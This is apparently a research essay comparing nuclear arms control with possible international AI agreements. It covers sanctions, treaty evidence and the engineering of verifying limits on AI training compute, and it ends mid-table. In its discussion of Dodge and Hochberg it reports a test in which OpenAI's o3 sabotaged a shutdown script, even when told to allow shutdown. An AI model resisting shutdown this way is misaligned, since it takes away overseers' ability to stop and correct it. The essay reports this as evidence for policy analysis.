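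Suppose ten governments consider building a nuclear weapon. Eight depend on American trade or protection and give up the idea because they expect sanctions. The other two depend on nobody, so they start anyway and continue despite sanctions. A list of all the sanctions imposed would show two failures and no successes, even though the threat of sanctions had deterred eight governments.

Miller tested this with worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law. After that, he found, sanctions did not halt programmes already under way, but countries that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start one. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes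 between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since.

The main difficulty is that a country that depends on the United States often has American protection too, and so has less need for a bomb. The same years also brought tighter controls on nuclear exports and many new members of the NPT. Miller's theory explains why dependent countries in particular stopped launching new programmes, and scholars who reviewed his later book on the subject in an ISSF roundtable broadly agreed that it made a strong contribution. But it is very hard to tell from statistics whether these countries feared losing American trade or American troops.

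For AI, this suggests making threats early and against countries that have something to lose. A credible threat to cut off chips might well persuade a country with no frontier developer not to host a secret one. China is in a different position because its laboratories are already training frontier models, and years of American chip controls have not stopped them.

Sanctions also have to end when the other side complies, or compliance gains it nothing. Miller (2019) recommended making relief prompt and meaningful, for example with government guarantees for companies that resume trade with the country. He also advised the United States to put nuclear weapons ahead of its other disputes, so that relief need not wait until all of them are settled. American chip controls on China have this problem, because they serve military and economic aims as well as safety.

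### When the reward is part of the danger

Trading access for restraint assumes that a country can receive a technology for peaceful use without getting much closer to a weapon. Fuhrmann questioned this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed up to the year 2000, and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced military threats. He reasoned that reactors and training give a country both the skills to build a bomb and the confidence to try.

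Matthew Kroenig argued in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that the danger lies in a narrower kind of aid, such as bomb designs and uranium enrichment plants. The IAEA's own assistance fits this view quite well, since its help with the fuel cycle (the steps that produce and process nuclear fuel) is strongly associated with weapons programmes. That is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the agency, because such help was part of what it offered in return for inspection.

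A country's wish for a bomb could also explain the link, since a government that secretly wants one has good reason to ask for a research reactor first. The aid would then be more a sign of its intentions than a cause of them. The number of agreements is also a rough measure of aid, because a small research deal counts the same as a power station.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reaches the more reassuring conclusion that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such a programme makes a weapon easier to build, but it also attracts inspectors and spies and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, especially if it depends on foreign fuel for its electricity.

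Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, since Fuhrmann counted aid agreements and Miller looked at energy programmes. Each agreement could make a country more able to build a bomb, while its growing dependence on suppliers made it less willing to. If so, trading access for restraint is safest when the supplier can withdraw what it has given and the recipient cannot use it to make what the agreement forbids.

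Altman's forum does fairly well by that standard, because companies can cut off a country's access to their models. However, users may already have copied some of the models' abilities through distillation. Belfield would instead reward countries with advanced chips, which they would need for a forbidden training run. If a government expelled the plan's auditors, it would still have the chips, just as North Korea kept its reactor.

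### Treaties in general, and the part played by punishment

When Nautilus asked Mathieu Poirier of York University in Canada whether treaties work, he answered "Not really" (*Do International Treaties Work?*). Poirier co-authored the largest review of the evidence, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team gathered 224 studies that tried to measure the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

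Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or the sea. Some treaties may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for breaking them.

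The team compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, seemed to make a treaty more effective. Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to be less effective, perhaps because each additional country wants some rule weakened.

This fits the argument of Downs and his co-authors, but it does not show that inspection is useless for AI. Oversight of a human rights treaty usually means that a committee reads governments' reports about themselves. An inspector at an enrichment plant instead takes samples, and governments usually need that kind of evidence before they enforce a weapons treaty.

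The review is also less informative about arms control than its title suggests. It began as a study of how international law affects health, and the published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, does not list security among the policy areas to compare. Poirier and Hoffman accept that there may be too few rigorous studies of some kinds of treaty.

The way the team combined its studies adds another problem. To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour, it turned each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of error:

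Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

Z is the effect divided by its standard error, so an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives the same Z as an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10. Trade produces plenty of precise data every year, while wars and weapons programmes are rare, so a security treaty could have a large effect and still produce a low Z. Governments may also choose strict enforcement only when they already mean to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

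### A sample with no AI treaty in it

The case for doing without inspection is weakest where a country could gain by cheating. The United States did not need germ weapons, so it did well to give them up even though the Soviet Union cheated. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a state may refuse to limit its AI if it cannot trust others to do the same. An AI agreement without inspection could still cover things that each country wants to do anyway, such as keeping its models away from terrorists, but it is unlikely to restrain a government that thinks it could win the AI race.

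None of the studies includes a treaty on AI, so applying their results to AI means assuming that governments will treat it as they treated the subjects of earlier treaties. That assumption is fairly reasonable for a country with no frontier developer. It would have to choose, much as South Korea did in the 1970s, between a risky programme of its own and the goodwill of a powerful supplier.

For the United States and China the assumption is much weaker. Fuhrmann and Lupu measured whether countries without the bomb tried to get it, and Miller measured whether countries gave in to American pressure. Neither studied whether a leading power would stop developing a technology in which it was ahead. The missile treaties are a closer comparison, but there are only a few, all between the same two governments, and they limited weapons that both already had in large numbers.

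The treaties were also made under political conditions that have since changed. The European Leadership Network's *Commentary pack 2024* (2024) points out that the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention date from a world with two superpowers, and the Chemical Weapons Convention from one that the United States dominated. An AI treaty would have to suit a world in which China is catching up and Russia routinely blocks the Security Council. It would also have to bind private companies that are richer and move faster than the chemical firms of the 1990s.

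Finally, these studies mostly measure change from year to year, which suits weapons that took a decade to build. If an AI developer can go from permitted work to a dangerous system within months, a treaty could look successful in the annual data until the year it failed.

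## Where AI resembles nuclear technology and where it does not

Using the nuclear record as a guide to AI assumes that the two technologies are alike in ways that affect agreements. Critics have disputed that assumption for years. Part of the disagreement is over what "AI" means, because the term can refer to a building full of chips, which has a good deal in common with a uranium enrichment plant, or to a downloaded model, which has almost nothing in common with a bomb.

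### What scholars use the comparison for

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that mentioned both AI and some part of nuclear history, then followed up the references. She kept a work if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. These criteria favour works by people who find the comparison useful, since a critic who rejects it has no nuclear lessons to recommend. The 43 works she kept therefore show how scholars use the analogy, but not how many accept it.

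Some studies cover the 1940s, when scientists tried to control a technology they could foresee but had not yet built. Others cover great-power rivalry, treaties and agencies, or safety rules for nuclear power stations. Toby Ord looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He concluded that even security as strict as the project's would leave rivals close behind, so AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build something powerful. If he is right, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would be hard to hold.

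Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

Hatz finds that the nuclear precedent gives scholars a vocabulary, warnings, and an excuse to discuss bold ideas that would otherwise sound naive. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. But a plan to count chips as the IAEA counts uranium works only if chips resemble uranium in the ways that matter for inspection.

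### The properties compared

| Property | Nuclear technology | AI | Effect of the difference on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium; the amount a bomb needs hardly changes | Advanced chips; the number needed falls as methods improve | Enforcement easier while few companies make the chips; verification harder each year |
| Visibility | Radioactive traces that last for years | Conspicuous buildings, but calculations that leave no residue | Verification harder |
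| Copying | Somebody has to build each bomb | Copies cost almost nothing | Verification and enforcement much harder |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine, research | Nearly every industry | Joining and verification harder; exclusion a stronger threat, but a costlier one |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly companies | Joining harder; verification sometimes easier |
| Speed of change | Years or decades | Months | All three harder |
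| Agreement about the danger | Wide | Disputed | Joining and enforcement harder |
| A demonstration | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None | Joining harder, though a disaster could also speed up the race |

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, make scarcity central to their case against the analogy. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. They accept that chips come closest to this in AI, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms have strong commercial reasons to catch up, and better methods can replace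 some of the hardware.

Uranium ore is fairly common, so the claim that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a few places overstates its contrast with AI. The main obstacle is building a plant to enrich the uranium, which Pakistan and North Korea both managed to do. A factory for advanced chips is probably harder to build than an enrichment plant.

The more serious difference is that physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA has been able to use the same significant quantities for decades. AI has no such constant, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its limits, and its members would have to agree to each change.

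Chips have one advantage over plutonium for enforcement. Plutonium-239, the type used in bombs, has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a country can keep a hidden stock indefinitely. Chips wear out, and newer ones soon outperform them. A country that loses its supply of new chips therefore falls behind within a few years unless it can make its own.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis (2023) base much of their objection on nuclear material being easier to detect than AI. They point out that plutonium and highly enriched uranium have unique signatures, and that inspectors can find the tiniest traces of them. AI is essentially software, so they conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for it.

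The claim that IAEA safeguards have been extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s is too generous, since Iran hid its enrichment work for about 17 years. But nuclear work is still easier to inspect after the fact than AI training, because a calculation leaves no material for inspectors to swab. In South Africa, inspectors could work out from the plant's history how much uranium it should have produced. An inspector who arrived a year after a secret training run would depend mainly on computer records, which the operator could delete.

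The ease of copying AI models is the hardest difference to get around. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) observes that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is fairly easy to notice. Little can stop the spread of a model once its developer has released it openly, and others can cheaply strip out its safeguards by training it further. South Africa's proof that it had dismantled six bombs has no equivalent for AI, because no country could prove that it had deleted every copy of a model. Since inspectors cannot recover a model after it has spread, an agreement has to apply before training.

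On the other hand, a safety technique is as easy to copy as a model. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared with the Soviet Union coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. According to a study by Jeffrey Ding described in Hatz's review, help with more complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. An AI safety method that fits in a published paper should therefore spread easily even between rivals, but one that requires engineers to open up their models to each other probably won't.

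### Civilian value and private owners

Klyman and Piliero say that a clear line separates peaceful from military nuclear work, since a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. They see no such line in AI, where a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin.

The line between civilian and military uses of nuclear technology is not entirely firm. The consultants who advised the American government in 1946 thought inspectors could not rely on it, and Iran's centrifuges could make either reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors in Iran could measure the level of enrichment, and negotiators could cap it. Nobody has found an equally clear measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

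Countries would also give up more by limiting AI than by limiting nuclear technology, because AI is more widely useful. Horowitz and Kahn write that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI may improve almost any business. A government that accepted a strict limit on AI would therefore give up economic growth as well as weapons, and its inspectors would often encounter commercial secrets. For the same reason, losing access to AI would hurt a country more than losing access to reactors, though the countries that cut it off would lose a customer.

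Private companies do most of that business. In 2023, they built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of the leading companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear strike on his own authority. Each company head can also decide alone to release an AI system that might harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through the people who misuse it.

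Private ownership of AI makes it harder for governments to join a treaty, because companies can lobby against it, as drug companies did against visits under the Biological Weapons Convention. But governments can still control AI companies. An order from the US Commerce Department in June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models, and the Chinese government has at least as much power over its own companies. Companies also find it harder than armies to keep secrets, because their staff change jobs and talk to journalists. A secret government project would lack that advantage, and a treaty that bound only companies would encourage governments to start one.

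### Speed, and the value of a small lead

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons depends on whether a country has them at all, since even the crudest bomb changes how others treat it. They say AI's value rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception because it could give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call it unproven.

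A technology that advances gradually is harder to regulate because there is no obvious place to draw the line. The NPT could divide countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. An AI treaty would also need a threshold, but many people would find it arbitrary and progress would soon overtake it.

But Horowitz and Kahn do not consider that an agreement would be easier to enforce if AI's value is gradual. A country that cheated a little would gain only a little, and the others could catch it and respond before it got far ahead. Cheating becomes almost impossible to punish only if a small lead can become permanent. So people who expect superintelligence have the strongest reason to want a treaty, but they should also be the most worried about whether it would hold.

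The speed of AI makes agreements harder to reach and enforce. A country may refuse to sign if it fears that the rules will be outdated before they take effect, and a violation may be over before inspectors or diplomats can react. Hatz sees a similar problem for scholars, because the best historical comparison may change faster than they can publish.

### Fear without a Hiroshima

After August 1945, nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do to a city. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that attention to it distracted from harms already happening to vulnerable groups. The evidence has changed since then, most visibly with the agent break-ins of 2026, but those did far less harm than the bombing of Hiroshima.

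The incidents also seem unlikely to produce lasting political pressure because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage, according to Minval Politika's Russian translation of an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in September 2026. The essay adds that the world must not wait for something worse.

This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but Hiroshima did not quickly produce an agreement either. It also showed other governments the weapon's power, and Stalin started his crash programme that same month. An AI disaster might frighten governments into talks, or it might convince them that they need the technology that caused it.

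AI and nuclear weapons may also differ in the kind of disaster they could cause. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. Its title compares the danger to nuclear winter instead. If the harm builds up slowly, there may never be a single event that convinces governments they need a treaty.

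### Luck and pressure in the nuclear record

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also argues that the nuclear order makes a poor model because it was never as successful as its admirers believe. It attributes much of the restraint to superpower pressure, as in South Korea, and to the bomb's cost, as in Sweden. Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes after becoming democracies that wanted better relations with their neighbours. The regime could do almost nothing to stop a government that was determined and could withstand pressure. Even China and France, two of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed to keep the bomb, did not join until 1992.

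The essay's example of Israeli air strikes destroying Iraq's nuclear programme is doubtful, because Iraq secretly began a much larger programme after the 1981 strike. The general point still holds, and it is worse news for AI than the essay's point about luck, because the pressure that worked on South Korea would not work on the United States or China.

Luck may have helped the world avoid nuclear war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officers planned an invasion without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had on the island. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and needed an escort of fighters carrying nuclear weapons. Going 81 years without a nuclear war does not show that the risk was small. If the chance of war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have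 had a 44 percent chance of getting through those years without one.

All this undermines the claim that arms control made the world safe. It is much less relevant to whether inspectors can catch somebody diverting uranium, the part of the record that most plans for an IAEA for AI borrow. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, does challenge this borrowing on the grounds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, while governments can track and count nuclear material.

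### Two scales for dual-use technology

Governments have managed to limit some technologies that have both military and civilian uses, but not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) explain the difference by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and how far the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the rest of a country's armed forces.

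Inspectors need close access to catch a violation when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widespread, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Either problem alone may be manageable, but a technology with both is the hardest to control, because the inspections that would reassure one side are the ones the other cannot accept. This argument extends Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure by explaining which technologies make it worst. Vaynman and Volpe tested the argument on data about modern weapons technologies, although somebody has to judge how alike each technology's uses are and how widespread it is.

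Some familiar cases fit the scales roughly like this:

| | Fairly separate from the civilian economy | Spread through the civilian economy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses look different | Long-range missiles, which satellites can count | Combat aircraft, which a 1990 treaty capped in Europe although many of their makers also build airliners |
| Uses look alike | Uranium enrichment, which needs close inspection but at only a few sites | Germs, and AI as a whole |

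AI as a whole falls in the hardest category to control by treaty. The same model can draft a contract and then a fraudulent email without any change to the machine, and it may be running in a hospital, a bank or an army headquarters. A treaty that tried to control all AI would need inspectors almost everywhere, and they would still struggle to recognise a violation.

Large training clusters are easier to monitor than other parts of AI because they are big, few companies can afford them, and they are easy to tell apart from ordinary offices. They are still harder to monitor than enrichment plants, because training looks like ordinary use from outside and the same buildings may hold trade secrets, customers' data and military work.

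If a treaty limits all AI training above a certain size, whatever its purpose, inspectors don't have to distinguish military projects from civilian ones. The consultants of 1946 wanted to ban national uranium mines for the same reason. Engineers can also design technology so that violations are easier to recognise. In Hatz's review, Hickey draws that lesson from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

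### If the comparison covers only chips

Defenders of the analogy answer most of the objections by arguing that it only needs to hold for compute, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories. They accept that software, uses and finished models are nothing like uranium. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz reviews, thinks that verifying limits on AI hardware could be made about as manageable as verification was in nuclear arms control, provided governments develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, also in the review, take only the idea of controlling an input from the nuclear case. They acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a model's weights could defeat hardware controls.

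Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities, but they agree that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models by controlling compute. They doubt that anyone could prevent misuse once such a model exists, and note that models only one generation behind are free to download.

Horowitz and Kahn go further, arguing that if free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the best chips misses most of what matters. This objection is strong if the worry is a terrorist with a downloaded model, but much weaker if the worry is superintelligence, which would presumably appear first in the largest clusters. The defenders' reply therefore supports the nuclear analogy for a limit on new frontier training, as long as such training needs a lot of hardware, but gives little support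 to an agency that promises to make AI safe in general.

The critics prefer other institutions as models. Afina and Lewis suggest releasing AI products in stages under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, and having an international panel gather evidence, as one does for climate change. Horowitz and Kahn favour standards bodies such as the one for civil aviation. In their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

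Klyman and Piliero want states to agree on rules for behaviour rather than limits on the technology. They cite the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, which requires warning of dangerous manoeuvres. A similar rule for AI might require advance notice of large training runs. They also cite the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal companies' secrets by hacking, though by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

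Aviation standards work largely because every airline wants its planes to land safely everywhere. Similar standards could help a lot with AI in hospitals and banks, but they would not stop two governments from racing towards a capability that each fears the other will get first. That race is the problem that led people to compare AI to nuclear technology.

### Whether a treaty would favour the cheat

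Some opponents think the rivalry itself rules out a treaty, even if the chips are easy to count. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China wants AI arms control because it would cheat and gain from doing so. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies.

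They reason that American courts and officials would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. They support this with China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also complain that treaties stopped the United States from learning about the restricted weapons, while a less scrupulous rival went on learning.

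Dodge and Hochberg add that verification is almost impossible because computing time, model weights and engineers are hard to inspect or cap. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them. The argument fits badly with the rest of the article, which proposes denying China chips, including through cloud services, and policing chips already sold. To do that, the United States would have to know where the chips are. If officials can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they have solved part of the verification problem, though they would still need China's cooperation to count the chips it makes itself.

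The historical cases also support a narrower conclusion than the one Dodge and Hochberg draw. They acknowledge that Germany's violations of Versailles were known at the time. The victors lacked the will to enforce the treaty, so better inspectors would not have helped, but the case does not show that cheating would go undetected.

We can reasonably assume that China would cheat if it expected to gain from it, and designers of self-enforcing agreements assume the same of every party. To make their case, Dodge and Hochberg would need to show that China could cheat on a useful scale before anyone noticed, that the United States could not then recover by resuming its own work, and that an unrestricted race is safer for the United States than a treaty with some cheating.

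They hardly address the last of these, and their own evidence makes it harder. They cite a test in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to find a way to control the spread of such technology, but conclude that America should go "as quickly as possible".

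The historian Niall Ferguson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues for a rapid move to détente, a deliberate easing of tension between the superpowers, based on AI arms control. For the comparison to hold, he would need to show that arms control helped cause the earlier détente, rather than just being a sign of it, and that the conditions behind that détente exist now. By 1972, when the superpowers first agreed to limit missiles, each could destroy the other and count the other's missiles by satellite. The United States and China have no comparable view of each other's AI, and a leader who hopes to win outright may not feel vulnerable.

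Shaw, Herzog and Potter want governments to act before the weapons exist. The treaties that banned nuclear weapons from Antarctica in 1959, from orbit in 1967 and from the seabed in 1971 are encouraging precedents, because nobody had yet put any there. An early ban is easier to agree on because no army depends on the weapon yet and no company earns money from it. But in 1899 the great powers agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and several of them refused to renew it in 1907, when flying machines had begun to look useful.

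To apply this to AI, the three would need to show that governments can define a forbidden system before anyone has built it, and that they would keep the promise once the system became attractive. It may already be too late to ban some capabilities in advance. Dodge and Hochberg note that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old. Superintelligence still seems to be ahead of us, so governments could ban it in time, but only if they know which systems to forbid before a developer builds one.

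## Whether AI rules could be checked: the engineering evidence

Many proposals for AI agreements assume that outsiders could check how much computing a country uses to train its models. Engineers have worked on this since 2023, when Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model) described a way to verify limits on large training runs. Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they were training and that developers keep records of their work, so that inspectors could compare the two. The same year, Mauricio Baker studied nuclear treaties to see which of their inspection methods might carry over to AI hardware.

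MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To show that it was complying, a government would declare its data centres and what they compute. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it kept to the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no other large data centres exist. A government could cheat by evading just one of these checks, so even perfect monitoring of declared chips would do little good if inspectors could not find undeclared ones.

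### How long a banned run takes

An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but training uses only part of that capacity. If it uses 40 percent:

time in seconds = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

With 1,000 chips, a run reaches the limit after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 100 chips it takes about 289 days. MIRI's own figures imply that each chip does 2.5 times as much useful work, which would cut these times to about 12 and 116 days.

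The IAEA reaches a conclusion about each country's nuclear programme roughly once a year, according to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. A developer with 1,000 chips could start and finish a banned run many times over in that period. Even if inspectors came every three months, a developer who knew the dates could train between visits. Surprise visits would work better. If they come at random times, the chance that at least one falls during the run is 1 − e^(−length of run ÷ average gap between visits):

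| Average gap between surprise visits | Run on 1,000 chips (29 days) | Run on 100 chips (289 days) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8% | 55% |
| Three months | 27% | 96% |
| One month | 62% | Nearly 100% |
| One week | 98% | Nearly 100% |

These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a banned run when they arrive during one. In the earlier example of cheating as a gamble, a party that stood to gain 10 and lose 30 would comply if its chance of being caught were at least 25 percent. Surprise visits every three months would be just enough. If the party stood to gain 100 instead, the chance would have to be at least 77 percent, which even monthly visits would not achieve. This is why most designs add equipment that monitors the chips continuously.

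### Counting and locating the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because so few factories make them. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories in the world produce the processors for AI chips, though he said it was hard to be sure. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, follow it to a data centre, and later check random samples to see that the chips were still there. China would also have to admit inspectors to its chip factories. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because such factories are so large and complex. Thieves or smugglers could still divert chips between the factory and the data centre.

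The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry and has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving very roughly a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for a thousand clusters like the one in the example.

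Once inspectors know where chips are, they can count them and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say governments could start doing this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors into the buildings.

The alternative is to have chips report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message, and the chip would reply with a digital signature made with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A distant chip cannot pretend to be closer, because its reply cannot travel faster than light. But someone who extracted the key could put it in another device that answers from the permitted place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect location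 checks to need chips that are harder to tamper with. The advantage of these checks is that a government could show which region its chips were in without letting foreigners into the building.

### What the chips are computing

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. Three of them use hardware, and the one that would reveal the most relies on security features inside the AI chips. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could keep a signed record of the chip's work, such as which code and data produced a given model. "Confidential computing" lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without revealing it to each other.

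Several chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced versions of confidential computing. Cloud customers mostly use it to hide their work from the company that runs the chips. An arms-control inspector has to worry about a more powerful owner, which may be a government with the chip in its own laboratory. The record so far is not reassuring. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security module that had a high security certificate. Intel reported 55 weaknesses in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Inspectors also cannot use these features to check older chips that lack them.

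Governments could instead attach separate devices, called "network taps", to the cables between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and the taps would record a random sample of it. Inspectors would look for traffic that did not fit the declared work. Both governments could examine a simple device much more thoroughly than an AI chip, and could add it to chips already in use. But manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre for the taps to capture everything that passes between the chips. Taps further from the chips would miss much of the traffic, and a tap is useless if the data is encrypted and the inspectors have no key.

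A cruder approach is to measure a site's electricity use, heat or electromagnetic signals, estimate how much computing it has done, and compare the total with what its owner declared. To check that the declared work is genuine, inspectors would re-run random pieces of it on computers that both sides trust. Just 60 re-runs would have a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one falsified piece if the developer had falsified 5 percent of them, and a 45 percent chance if it had falsified 1 percent. The harder problem is that a developer might forge records that still give the right answer when re-run. Researchers have proposed tests to detect this, but Baker and colleagues still list it as an open problem.

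Power meters also have the same problem that IAEA inspectors face at a large plutonium plant, where a small percentage error can hide enough material for a bomb. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 1 percent of a month's computing. If the estimate of total computing could be wrong by 5 percent, the run would fall within the margin of error. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the whole site for 289 days and be very hard to miss. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that takes thousands of chips several months, and MIRI's limit is below that scale.

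Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs impractical, so that inspectors have less to measure. Engineers would connect, say, 128 chips closely to one another but give the group only a very slow link to the outside. A link of about 0.4 megabytes a second would still let the group answer users' questions at 100,000 word fragments a second. To train a large model together, however, groups must keep sending one another updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full update is about 200 gigabytes and would take nearly six days over that link, and training needs many thousands of updates. The approach looks promising because it needs little new technology, but developers are learning to train models with much less communication, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

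### People who might talk

The other three layers in the report by Baker and colleagues rely on people, and governments could introduce them soon. Whistleblower programmes would give employees regular private contact with inspectors and perhaps rewards for reporting violations. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Intelligence agencies would continue to recruit informants and intercept communications.

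Large AI projects employ many possible witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many who built and maintained the data centres. Staff could also reveal tampering with chips or meters, which makes the hardware checks more reliable.

But a government planning to cheat would avoid its most open company. It could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and AI systems that write code and run experiments make smaller teams more practical. Employees in China, or in a secret American project, would risk severe punishment for talking to a foreign inspector. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other government's permission, but they often cannot show third countries how they got it.

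Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. If three independent layers each had a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 78 percent chance. That figure is too optimistic for the three layers that rely on people, because a small, carefully guarded team would weaken all of them at once. Hardware checks fail for different reasons, so combining them with whistleblowers should help more than adding another way of questioning the same staff.

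### Finding sites that nobody declared

A large data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of so much heat. Scher compares one H100's use of electricity to that of an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. The following table combines the descriptions by Koopmanschap and Barten with the running times calculated above:

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Appearance from outside |
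|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | A huge site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
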